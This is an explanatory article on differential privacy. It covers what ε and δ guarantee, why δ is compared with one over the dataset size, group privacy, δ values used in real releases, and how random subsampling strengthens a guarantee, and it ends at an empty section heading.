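# Choosing δ in differential privacy: the one-over-n convention, random sampling, and trading ε against δ

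## What do ε and δ promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on procedures that publish results computed from personal data. A procedure that meets it produces any given result with nearly the same probability whether or not any one person's data is included. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the idea in 2006. Its most prominent use so far is the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau added random noise to published tables, according to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025). Two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), set the strength of the protection, and lower values of each give stronger protection. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives typical values of about 1 for ε and at most one in a million for δ.

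Such a condition is needed because totals can reveal facts about individuals. Dwork and Roth (2014), in the standard textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, imagine asking a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named Mr. X have it. Each answer covers a large group, and subtracting one from the other gives Mr. X's status. A curator could refuse such pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information. Adding noise to the answers works better, because the difference between two noisy totals no longer reliably gives his status.

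A *mechanism* is any randomised procedure that takes a dataset and publishes an output, such as a noisy count or a trained model. The randomness is essential. Suppose a procedure with no randomness gives different outputs on two datasets. If we change the first dataset into the second one record at a time, the output must change at some step. Anyone who knows that the real data are either the dataset just before that step or the one just after it can tell from the output which one it is.

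### Neighbouring datasets and the pure guarantee

The condition compares *neighbouring datasets*, meaning two datasets that differ in one person's data. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two versions. In *unbounded differential privacy*, one dataset is the other with a person added or removed. In *bounded differential privacy*, one person's data changes and the size stays the same, so a mechanism may publish the exact number of people. Replacing a record amounts to deleting one and adding another, as Damien Desfontaines observes in *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, so the same mechanism can have an ε twice as large under the bounded definition as under the unbounded one.

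"One person's data" also needs a definition. Deployments often protect everything one user contributed, but some protect only one user's activity on one day, according to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). A film-recommendation service that protects single ratings hides whether someone watched a particular western, but it can still reveal that the person loves westerns.

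A mechanism M has a *pure guarantee* with parameter ε if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Because the guarantee also holds with D and D′ swapped, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, and the output carries no information about anyone.

An attacker who knows every record except the target's may still be unsure whether the target is in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds that the target is in the data by the ratio, which is at most e^ε. The table gives the highest probability this attacker can reach from starting beliefs of 50% and 1%.

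| ε | e^ε | From 50%, at most | From 1%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3 | 75.0% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

When ε is below about 1, the attacker remains roughly as unsure as before seeing the output. At ε = 8, the pure guarantee rules out very little. These are upper bounds, so a mechanism with a large ε may leak less. The output that reaches the bound may be extremely unlikely, or the attacker may lack the knowledge needed to exploit it.

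Differential privacy always compares the case where a person is in the data with the case where they are not. A study that finds that smoking causes cancer will change what an insurer believes about a smoker, and the insurer may charge the smoker more. But the insurer would have learned the same from a study without that smoker, so differential privacy does not count this as a leak.

### Adding δ

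The (ε, δ) guarantee, which the literature often calls approximate differential privacy, loosens the pure one by a fixed amount:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The guarantee is called pure when δ = 0. The factor e^ε multiplies the probability of a set of outputs, so the change it allows is proportional to that probability, whereas δ adds the same allowance for common and rare outputs. If some outputs are impossible without a certain person's data, a pure guarantee also forbids them when that data is included. An (ε, δ) guarantee allows them with a total probability of up to δ, so a mechanism that publishes a few people's records outright can still satisfy it if δ is large.

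Both guarantees still hold after any further computation on the output, as long as that computation does not use the data again.

### Privacy loss, and what δ measures

The exact meaning of δ rests on one more quantity. The *privacy loss* of an output is the logarithm of how much likelier that output is under one neighbouring dataset than under the other:

loss(y) = ln( P[M(D) = y] / P[M(D′) = y] ).

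For outputs on a continuous scale, densities replace probabilities. Desfontaines, in *The privacy loss random variable*, uses a count of blue-eyed people. The true count is 1,000, and an attacker is trying to tell whether it is 1,000 or 1,001. The mechanism adds Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a peak, scaled so that ε equals ln 3. If the published figure is 999, it is three times as likely under the true dataset as under the other, so the loss is ln 3. A figure of 1,000.5 is equally likely under both, so the loss is zero. A figure of 1,003 has a loss of −ln 3 and makes the wrong answer look more likely to the attacker. The loss thus varies with the noise, and a pure guarantee means the loss never exceeds ε.

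If a mechanism's privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ for all neighbours, then the mechanism has the (ε, δ) guarantee. The converse is false, as Canonne (2021) notes in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, so a mechanism can have the guarantee even though its loss exceeds ε with probability greater than δ. Dwork and Roth's textbook has a sentence that treats the guarantee as a bound of δ on that probability, and Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, call this misreading widespread, especially in applied work.

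What δ does measure follows from the definition in a few steps. Fix ε and two neighbours D and D′. The smallest δ that works for them is the largest value, over all sets S, of P[M(D) ∈ S] − e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]. Each output y in S contributes P[M(D) = y] − e^ε · P[M(D′) = y] to this difference, and the contribution is positive exactly when the loss of y is above ε. So the worst set contains every output with a loss above ε and no others. Taking P[M(D) = y] out of each contribution leaves 1 − e^(ε − loss), and therefore

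δ(ε) = the expected value of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − loss)),

where the expectation runs over the outputs of M(D), for whichever pair of neighbours makes it largest. Each output with too high a loss counts towards δ in proportion to how far it overshoots. An output whose loss is 0.1 above ε gets a weight of about 0.1, one that overshoots by 3 gets 0.95, and only an output that rules out D′ altogether gets the full weight of 1. Since no weight is above 1, the exact δ can never be larger than the probability that the loss exceeds ε.

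The probability that the loss exceeds ε is often much larger than the exact δ. With normally distributed noise of variance 3 on Desfontaines's count, the loss exceeds ln 3 about 5% of the time, while the exact δ at ε = ln 3 is about 1.1%. *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (2026), a paper on systems that shuffle messages to hide who is writing to whom, describes the extreme case, ε = 0. If the outputs shift an attacker's beliefs only slightly, the exact δ is tiny, even though the probability of some shift is nearly 1.

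δ still bounds the probability of a loss above a threshold somewhat higher than ε. For any t > ε, every output with a loss above t counts toward δ with a weight of at least 1 − e^(ε − t), so the probability of such a loss is at most δ / (1 − e^(ε − t)). With t = 2ε this is δ / (1 − e^−ε), which for ε = 1 is only about 1.6 times δ. The bound is much weaker when t is very close to ε. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a manager who is 50% sure that a particular employee gave a bad review, and who then sees survey counts released with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Under a pure guarantee, the manager's belief would always end up between 48% and 52%. With δ = 10⁻⁷, they can show only that it does so with probability at least 99%, not the 99.99999% that the loose reading of δ would give.

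Researchers have also defined privacy by the simpler condition, but later processing can break it. Suppose a rare output has a very high loss and a common output has a loss of exactly ε. Merging them gives a common output with a loss slightly above ε, so the probability of exceeding ε jumps although nobody has learned anything new. The weighted version does not have this defect, and it became the standard.

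### One mechanism, many pairs

Randomised response is an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second flip decides between "yes" and "no". The reported answer matches the truth with probability 3/4. No one reading a "yes" can be sure it is true, but a researcher with many answers can estimate the share of respondents whose true answer is "yes" by doubling the reported fraction of "yes" answers and subtracting a half.

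Here the neighbouring datasets are one person's true "yes" and the same person's true "no". A reported "yes" has probability 3/4 under the first and 1/4 under the second, so its loss is ln 3. A reported "no" has a loss of −ln 3. The mechanism therefore has a pure guarantee with ε = ln 3. For any smaller ε, only the "yes" overshoots, and the formula gives

δ(ε) = 3/4 · (1 − e^ε/3) = (3 − e^ε)/4, for ε from 0 to ln 3.

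Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, have a general formula for randomised response that agrees with this one. Three points on the curve:

| ε | Smallest valid δ | Probability that the loss exceeds ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| ln 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| ln 3 | 0 | 0 |

All three pairs hold at once for the same coins and the same survey, so switching from one to another changes nothing about what respondents reveal. The δ of 0.25 at ε = ln 2 reflects a loss that is moderately above ln 2 three quarters of the time. It does not mean that something goes badly wrong a quarter of the time, since no answer ever has a loss above ln 3.

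The function δ(ε) is the mechanism's *privacy-loss curve*. Balle and colleagues call it the privacy profile and note that every mechanism has one, including mechanisms with a pure guarantee. Any pair (ε, δ) on or above the curve is valid. A statement such as "this release is (1, 10⁻⁶)-differentially private" gives one of infinitely many valid pairs.

### Gaussian noise

The *Gaussian mechanism* adds normally distributed noise to a number or vector before publishing it. Its privacy depends on μ, the largest change one person can make to the result, divided by the noise's standard deviation. A headcount, which one person changes by 1, has μ = 0.5 if the noise has a standard deviation of 2.

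The Gaussian mechanism has no pure guarantee at any ε. If a headcount is 1,001 with a certain person and 1,000 without, and the noise has standard deviation 1, the loss rises linearly with the published figure. At 1,005 the loss is 4.5, so that figure is 90 times likelier with the person than without. At 1,010 the loss is 9.5 and the factor is above 13,000. For any ε, a large enough published figure has a loss above ε. But even with the person included, a figure of 1,005 or more comes up only about three times in 100,000, and one of 1,010 or more practically never. With Laplace noise, the loss stops growing once the published figure lies beyond both counts.

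A small δ allows for those rare outputs. Analysts want normal noise because its tails fall off faster than those of Laplace noise, and because the sum of several normal errors is again normal, which simplifies the analysis of repeated releases. The loss is also normal, with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ, so μ alone determines the curve δ(ε). *Gaussian differential privacy* uses normal noise as a standard for other mechanisms. A mechanism meets the standard with parameter μ if telling its outputs on neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

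### What an attacker can guess

That last definition treats privacy as a test in which an attacker sees the output and has to decide whether a certain person is in the data. The false positive rate α is how often the attacker says "in" when the person is out, and the true positive rate is how often the attacker says "in" when the person is in. An attacker who ignores the output and guesses at random has equal rates. Whatever balance the attacker wants between false positives and true positives, the best method is to say "in" when the privacy loss is above some threshold.

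A single (ε, δ) pair caps the true positive rate at

min( e^ε · α + δ, 1 − e^−ε · (1 − α − δ) ).

The first part is the definition, with S as the set of outputs on which the attacker says "in". The second comes from applying the definition to the outputs on which the attacker says "out", with the two datasets swapped. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives finds at most 2.7% of the people who are in the data. With ε = 8 and the same δ, the cap is 99.97% at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 30% at a rate of one in ten thousand.

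When α = 0, the cap is δ, so an attacker who never wrongly says "in" can correctly say it with probability at most δ. This is perhaps the most useful plain reading of δ. It limits how often an attacker can be certain that someone is in the data, while the loose reading covers any privacy loss above ε.

The cap that one (ε, δ) pair puts on an attacker's true positive rate can be well above what any attacker can achieve. In randomised response, suppose an attacker tries to identify people whose true answer is "yes", with a 5% false positive rate. The pair (ln 3, 0) caps the true positive rate at 15%, (ln 2, 0.25) at 35% and (0, 0.5) at 55%. All three caps are correct, but no attacker can exceed 15%. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show that combining the caps from every pair on the curve gives the exact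 limit.

### Several releases

People's data are usually used in more than one publication. Steinke gives the example of an employer who sees a regularly updated count of staff in cancer treatment and notices that it rose on the day a new employee started. *Composition* is the combined guarantee of several mechanisms run on the same data. The simplest rule is to add the ε's and add the δ's. Twelve monthly releases, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁷, together satisfy ε = 6 and δ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The rule holds even when the analyst picks each mechanism after seeing the earlier outputs, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes.

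In the pure case with independent noise, the probability of a series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the probability ratios multiply and the losses add. If no single loss exceeds its own ε, the total loss cannot exceed the sum of the ε values.

For pure guarantees, this rule is the best possible in general. Steinke shows that the privacy loss from k counts with Laplace noise can reach the full sum, but only when all k noise draws fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2^−k. For twenty counts that is about one in a million. A small δ lets the analyst ignore such unlikely cases, and the resulting reduction in total ε grows with the number of releases. Dwork and Roth consider a man who appears in 10,000 databases over his lifetime, each with a pure guarantee of ε = 1/801. Adding these up gives a total ε of about 12.5, but allowing a δ of e^−32, roughly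 one in a hundred trillion, reduces it to about 1.

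## Why is δ compared with one over the size of the dataset?

Most advice is to choose a δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset. n does not appear in the definition of the (ε, δ) guarantee, but the comparison comes from a mechanism that meets the definition while publishing people's complete records.

### Publishing records at random

This mechanism publishes each record in full with probability δ, independently of the others. The remaining records do not affect the output.

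It satisfies (0, δ). Take a dataset D that includes a certain person and a neighbour D′ without that person, and let R be the random list of records published from everyone else. On D′ the output is R. On D it is R with probability 1 − δ, and R plus the person's record with probability δ. So for every set S of outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (1 − δ) · P[R ∈ S] + δ ≤ P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the other direction, P[M(D′) ∈ S] = P[R ∈ S], which is at most (1 − δ) · P[R ∈ S] + δ and therefore at most P[M(D) ∈ S] + δ. The same argument works if the neighbours differ by a replaced record, because both still produce R with probability 1 − δ.

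For any one person the risk of exposure is δ, whatever the size of the dataset. The size matters only when we ask how many people the mechanism exposes, which is δn on average. For a dataset of one million people:

| δ | Records published on average | Chance of publishing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10⁻⁶ (1/n) | 1 | 63% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (1/n^1.1) | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1% |
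| 10⁻¹² (1/n²) | 0.000001 | one in a million |

With δ = 1/n, the chance that the mechanism exposes nobody is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, for any dataset of more than a few dozen people. The chance that it exposes at least one person is therefore about 63%, almost regardless of n. With δ = 1/n², the expected number of exposed people is 1/n, so larger datasets are safer.

Another mechanism always publishes one record, chosen uniformly at random. Changing one person's record changes the output only if the mechanism picks that person, which happens with probability 1/n, so the mechanism satisfies (0, 1/n)-differential privacy. Yet every run publishes someone's full record. A third mechanism publishes the whole dataset with probability δ and nothing otherwise. It satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy and exposes δn people on average. With δ = 1/n, that average is one person, but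 each run exposes either everyone, with probability 1/n, or nobody.

No mechanism with the same δ can do worse by this measure, because δ caps an attacker's chance of becoming certain that a given person is in the data. An attacker can therefore identify at most δn people this way on average. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide to training machine-learning models with differential privacy, gives this worst case as the reason for choosing δ much smaller than 1/n.

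### A ceiling, and why it is no safe level

*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) reaches the same threshold by considering δ alone, with ε = 0. Any dataset of n records can be turned into any other by replacing at most n records, one at a time. Each replacement shifts the probability of a set of outputs by at most δ, so if δ is at most 1/(2n), the total shift is at most 1/2. The output is then independent of the data at least half the time, even when the two datasets have no records in common, so the mechanism is useless for statistics. If δ is 1/(2n) or more, the definition permits a mechanism that publishes a random person's record half the time.

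So an additive allowance alone is either too small to be useful or large enough to expose someone's data. In an (ε, δ) guarantee, the factor e^ε has to allow the useful information through, and a δ far below 1/n keeps the additive term from allowing much of it.

The argument shows that a δ of 1/n or more is too large, because the guarantee then allows a mechanism that exposes somebody every time. It is much less informative about values just below 1/n. At δ = 1/(10n), the random-release mechanism still exposes somebody in roughly one run out of ten. In small datasets, even a δ well below 1/n can leave individuals badly protected. In a survey of 50 people, δ = 1/500 is a tenth of 1/n, yet the guarantee allows each respondent a 0.2% chance of having their full record published.

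Accepting one victim in a million is also a social judgement. Dwork and Roth discuss a "just a few" philosophy, which considers a technique adequate if it compromises only a handful of participants. They grant that the view has some merit, since it weighs costs against benefits, but point out that the few may be outliers, for whom privacy often matters most. They present differential privacy as the alternative for those who reject this philosophy, but a δ of 1/n still permits mechanisms that compromise a few participants.

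### From negligible δ to a rule of thumb

*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) introduced the (ε, δ) definition. Many of the early researchers were cryptographers, who call a probability negligible if, as the problem size n grows, it eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in n, such as 1/n, 1/n² or 1/n¹⁰. Early theoretical work required δ to be negligible in this sense, or close to it. For example, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *A Note on Differential Privacy*, assumed in many of their proofs that δ was at most of order 1/n².

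Dwork and Roth's 2014 textbook kept the strict standard that δ should be less than the inverse of any polynomial in the size of the database. They call values of order 1/n "very dangerous" because of the random-release mechanism. Vadhan also insists on a cryptographically negligible δ, which he interprets as a bound on the chance of a catastrophe such as publishing the entire dataset.

This standard describes how δ should shrink as datasets grow, but it does not set a value for a particular dataset. For example, the function n^(−ln n) is negligible, yet for a million records it gives a δ of about 10⁻⁸³, which is too small to be practical for training a model.

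In practice, machine-learning researchers often set δ to 1/n, 1/n^1.1, or a round power of ten below 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a δ much smaller than 1/n and cite Dwork and Roth's textbook for this, although the textbook's requirement is much stricter. Choosing 1/n^1.1 over 1/n adds little margin. It makes δ smaller by a factor of n^0.1, which is about 3 for 50,000 records, 4 for a million and 8 for a billion.

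### What a Bayesian attacker can learn

The random-release argument involves only the people whom an attacker can identify for certain. Kasiviswanathan and Smith asked a broader question, which leads to a much smaller δ. Their attacker may start with any probability distribution over possible datasets, and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the output. They compare the result with the distribution the attacker would have reached if the mechanism had run with person i's record replaced by a fixed default value. The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any statement about the data. A mechanism has (ε′, δ′) *semantic privacy* if, with probability at least 1 − δ′, this distance is at most ε′ for all n people at once.

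The journal version, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2014), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, proves that if δ < ε²/n, then an (ε, δ) guarantee on a dataset of n people implies semantic privacy with

ε′ = e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ) and δ′ = 4√(nδ).

A later revision of Kasiviswanathan and Smith's paper has the slightly stricter condition δ < (1 − e^−ε)²/n and the same two formulas.

The n in these formulas comes from protecting everyone at once. For one person, an output is bad if that person's data shifts the attacker's beliefs by more than a factor of e^(3ε) plus an allowance a. If bad outputs were common, they could be combined with the statements they make too believable into a single event that breaks the (ε, δ) guarantee. This limits the probability of a bad output to about 2δ/a, plus a term that does not depend on a. The probability that the output is bad for at least one of n people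 is at most n times this bound. Taking a = √(nδ) makes the main term 2√(nδ), and the condition on δ keeps the other term no larger than that.

With δ = 1/n, the formula gives δ′ = 4, which is uninformative because a probability is never above 1. The same problem arises for any δ of 1/(16n) or more, which includes the popular 1/n^1.1 unless n exceeds 16¹⁰, about 1.1 trillion. To bring δ′ down to 1%, δ must be at most 1/(160,000 · n), or about 6 × 10⁻¹² for a million people. With δ = 1/n² for the same million, δ′ is 0.4%.

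The theorem gives only an upper limit on what an attacker might learn, so a mechanism with a δ of 1/n can be far safer than the formula suggests. The theorem is also informative only for small ε. The distance between two sets of beliefs is never above 1, and e^(3ε) − 1 reaches 1 at ε ≈ 0.23, so the theorem gives no useful limit for the values of ε common in machine learning, whatever δ is. Finally, the probability 1 − δ′ holds on average over datasets drawn from the attacker's own beliefs, and Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the guarantee can fail for an attacker whose beliefs do not match reality.

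The case for an extremely small δ has also weakened as the proof improved. In the 2008 version, δ′ was of order n√δ, so δ had to be far below 1/n². The current version requires δ to be far below 1/n, with a margin that depends on how small δ′ needs to be. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* notes that Bayesian results for (ε, δ) guarantees remain more limited than results that treat the attacker as running a statistical test.

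### Mechanisms in use rarely fail all at once

The usual reply to this argument is that nobody deploys the random-release mechanism. Canonne uses the mechanism to explain the 1/n rule in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, but argues that such catastrophes cannot really happen with the algorithms people use, because the probability of large privacy losses falls off smoothly. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish catastrophic failure, where a mechanism publishes part or all of the data, from graceful failure, where the privacy loss exceeds ε but a looser bound still holds. They classify the Gaussian mechanism as failing gracefully.

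Suppose a hospital network publishes the number of its one million patients who have diabetes, adding normal noise with standard deviation 4, so that μ = 0.25. At ε = 1, the smallest valid δ is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly three times 1/n. The worst-case reading of this δ would allow about three fully exposed patients per release, but the real mechanism fully exposes no one. For any given patient, the privacy loss exceeds 1 with probability about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and exceeds 2 with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

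Simulations support the same conclusion for Bayesian bounds. In *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who knows everyone in a dataset but one and tries to identify the last person. They bounded how much a release can change the attacker's belief about that person. The bound can fail, and the general limit on the chance of failure grows with the number of candidates for the last place. For the Gaussian mechanism, they calculated a sharper limit and simulated a million noisy releases for each of 1,000 datasets. With 90 people drawn from a population of 100, the bound failed about one-hundredth as often as the sharper limit allowed. The simulation used a tiny population and a δ of about 0.08, far above any sensible value, so it is better evidence for the direction of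 the gap than for its size.

The reply depends on knowing which mechanism produced the result. A few mechanisms in real use do have a fixed chance of total failure, and the random-release calculation is roughly accurate for them. Someone who sees only ε = 1 and δ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ for a million people cannot tell whether the mechanism adds noise to a headcount or publishes about three randomly chosen records. When the mechanism is unknown, 1/n is still a sensible ceiling for δ.

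### Which n?

In the calculation of expected victims, n is the number of units that the guarantee protects. That is the number of training examples if the guarantee covers one example, or the number of users if it covers everything one user contributed. Dwork and Roth give the example of a social network, where a guarantee might cover a person with all their friendships or only a single friendship. A mechanism that publishes each friendship with probability δ exposes someone with 200 friends almost 200 times as often as someone with one.

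Since δ adds up over releases, the total over the period of interest is what should be compared with 1/n. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation's page-view statistics have protected each user's activity on each day with ε = 0.72 and δ = 10⁻⁵ since February 2023. For someone who reads Wikipedia every day, simple addition gives a total δ of about 0.0037 over a year.

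**Groups.** The same problem arises for families, or for one person with many records. Let D₀ and D_k be datasets that differ in k people, and change one person at a time. The first step gives P[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ. Applying the guarantee again to the probability on the right multiplies the first δ by nothing and the next one by e^ε, and so on. After k steps,

P[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D_k) ∈ S] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

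The bracket equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), the form that Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, use. Dwork and Roth give the simpler and looser guarantee (kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ), which replaces every term in the bracket by the largest. Starting from ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| People in the group | ε for the group | δ for the group, exact sum | δ for the group, simpler form |
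|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 5 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.081 |
| 15 | 15 | above 1 | above 1 |

With a pure guarantee, only ε grows as the group gets larger. When δ > 0, δ also grows exponentially, and no guarantee remains at 15 people. The growth is slow when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, the δ for ten people is only about 16 times the δ for one. The row for two people also covers replacing one record.

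Some weakening of the guarantee for larger groups is deliberate. Dwork and Roth remark that a survey's answers ought to change if all the cancer patients surveyed were replaced by healthy teenagers. But the formula matters when the protected unit is smaller than a person. Google collects new words from users of its Gboard keyboard with ε = 0.32 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a single word, and Desfontaines records that each user contributes up to 60 words in 60 days. For all 60 words of one user, the general formula gives ε = 19.2 and a δ of about 0.06. Google's mechanism may well protect users much better than that, but the word-level ε and δ alone do not establish it.

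Under the add-or-remove definition, the size of the dataset is itself personal information. Announcing δ = 1/n, with n computed from the data, reveals the exact size, so anyone who knows everyone else in the dataset can tell whether a given person is in it. The problem is worse if the noise depends on that δ, because neighbouring datasets then receive different amounts of noise, and a proof that assumes a fixed amount no longer applies.

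Vadhan avoids the problem by treating n as public, which fits the replacement definition. Steinke and Steinke fix a public n in advance, then discard records from a larger dataset or add empty records to a smaller one. They also mention using part of the privacy budget to get a noisy estimate of n. For choosing δ alone, it is easier to start from a public upper bound on n. For example, a clinic in a town of 80,000 can set δ = 10⁻⁸ without looking at its patient list.

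### Values in use

The table's last column gives the number of protected units at which δ would equal 1/n. If a dataset has more units than that, its δ is above the 1/n ceiling. The first two rows are standard benchmarks for image classifiers, and VaultGemma is a language model that Google trained with differential privacy and released in 2025. The other values come from Desfontaines's list.

| Release | One protected unit | δ | δ equals 1/n at n = |
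|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | one image | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| ImageNet classifiers | one image | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 million |
| 2020 US Census | one person | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| Facebook data on shared links | one action, such as sharing a link | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| Microsoft data on human trafficking | one victim | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 172,000 |
| LinkedIn audience queries | one user, for one analyst in one month | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 143 million |
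| Google Shopping page views | one user's activity on one day | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion |
| VaultGemma | 1,024 consecutive tokens of text | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 billion |
| Gboard new words | one word | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion |
| Google urban mobility data | one user's trips between two places in one week | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so its customary δ of 10⁻⁵ is half of 1/n. With this δ, the random-release mechanism would publish at least one image about 39% of the time. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, so 1/n is 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. Its customary δ is slightly higher and looks like 1/n rounded up, which shows how literally people take 1/n as a target. The census is the clearest case of a δ above 1/n. Its δ of 10⁻⁵ times about 331 million residents is roughly 3,300, though the Census Bureau's noise does not fail all at once as random release does.

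Several organisations use 10⁻⁵ for datasets of very different kinds, which suggests they chose it more by habit than by calculation. The choice can even vary between reports on the same model. Desfontaines lists Gboard's next-word prediction models at δ = 10⁻⁵, with ε between 0.69 and 10.61 depending on the language, next to a chart for δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Both can be correct, because Google tracks the privacy of these models with a measure that converts to an (ε, δ) pair at any δ.

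Google's mobility data has the smallest δ in the table, far below any standard discussed here, and ε = 0.66, but that does not make its protection the strongest. The guarantee covers only whether a user travelled from one particular area to another in a given week. The original paper did not make this limit explicit, and its authors published a clarification after other researchers pointed out that readers could take the guarantee to cover everything about a user.

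## How does random sampling strengthen a guarantee, and what happens to δ?

A mechanism run on a random sample of a dataset protects people better than the same mechanism run on the whole dataset, because the computation leaves out most people's data and outsiders cannot tell whose it used. This effect, called *amplification by subsampling*, lowers both ε and δ. It makes it practical to train a model in thousands of noisy steps while keeping the total δ near 1/n.

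Random sampling can strengthen the guarantee even for someone who cannot change the mechanism. Balle and colleagues mention Apple's iOS and Google's Chrome, which collect data with privacy parameters that users cannot change. If those parameters seem too weak, one remedy is to pass only a random sample of the data to the built-in mechanism.

### The theorem

Suppose a mechanism has an (ε, δ) guarantee. Before running it, the analyst draws a sample that each person's data enters with probability q, independently of everyone else's, and keeps the sample secret. This is *Poisson sampling*, and q is the *sampling rate*. If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person, the sampled mechanism has the guarantee

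ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

*On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (2011) gives an early proof of this result. Balle and colleagues later used one general argument to derive it and the corresponding results for other kinds of sampling.

δ always falls by the factor q. ε falls by nearly the same factor only if it is small to begin with. At a sampling rate of 1%, sampling divides an ε of 0.1 by 95 and an ε of 1 by 59.

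The proof has two cases, depending on whether the sample contains a given person. Let D be a dataset that includes that person, D′ the same dataset without them, and S any set of outputs. Let A be the probability that the output falls in S when the mechanism runs on a random sample of everyone else, and B the same probability when the person is added to that sample.

On D′ the probability of S is simply A. On D, the person stays out of the sample with probability 1 − q and joins it with probability q, so the probability of S is

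(1 − q)·A + q·B.

The samples behind A and B differ in one person, so the original guarantee gives B ≤ e^ε · A + δ. Substituting this,

(1 − q)·A + q·B ≤ (1 − q)·A + q·(e^ε · A + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·A + qδ.

The factor in front of A is e^ε′, and the last term is δ′. In the opposite direction, the original guarantee also gives A ≤ e^ε · B + δ, which puts a lower limit on B. Steinke shows that this leads to the same ε′ and δ′.

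The argument works only if the rest of the sample looks the same whether or not the person is in it. Steinke gives an example where this fails, a sampler that takes the whole dataset with probability q and nobody otherwise. Each person is still included with probability q, but the samples with and without that person differ in everybody's data, so the amplification is lost.

No better formula holds for all mechanisms. Balle and colleagues prove this with a mechanism that checks whether one particular person is in the sample and reports the answer by randomised response. With the coin flips from the first section, the mechanism reports "yes" with probability 3/4 if the person is in the sample and 1/4 if not. At q = 0.01, the probability of a "yes" is 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.255 if the person is in the dataset and 0.25 if not. The ratio is 1.02, exactly what the theorem gives for ε =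 ln 3.

### Publishing the sample itself

Sampling cannot make up for a mechanism's lack of protection. A mechanism that copies its input to its output satisfies (0, 1), as every mechanism does, because a δ of 1 allows anything. With sampling at rate q, the theorem gives (0, q).

Raising ε does not lower that δ, because a person's record appears with probability q if they are in the dataset and cannot appear otherwise.

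With q = 1/n, this is the random-release mechanism at δ = 1/n. Drawing exactly one record instead gives the mechanism that always exposes somebody. The US Census Bureau publishes 1% samples of the population, and a raw sample of that size would have δ = 0.01 at every ε.

### One noisy training step

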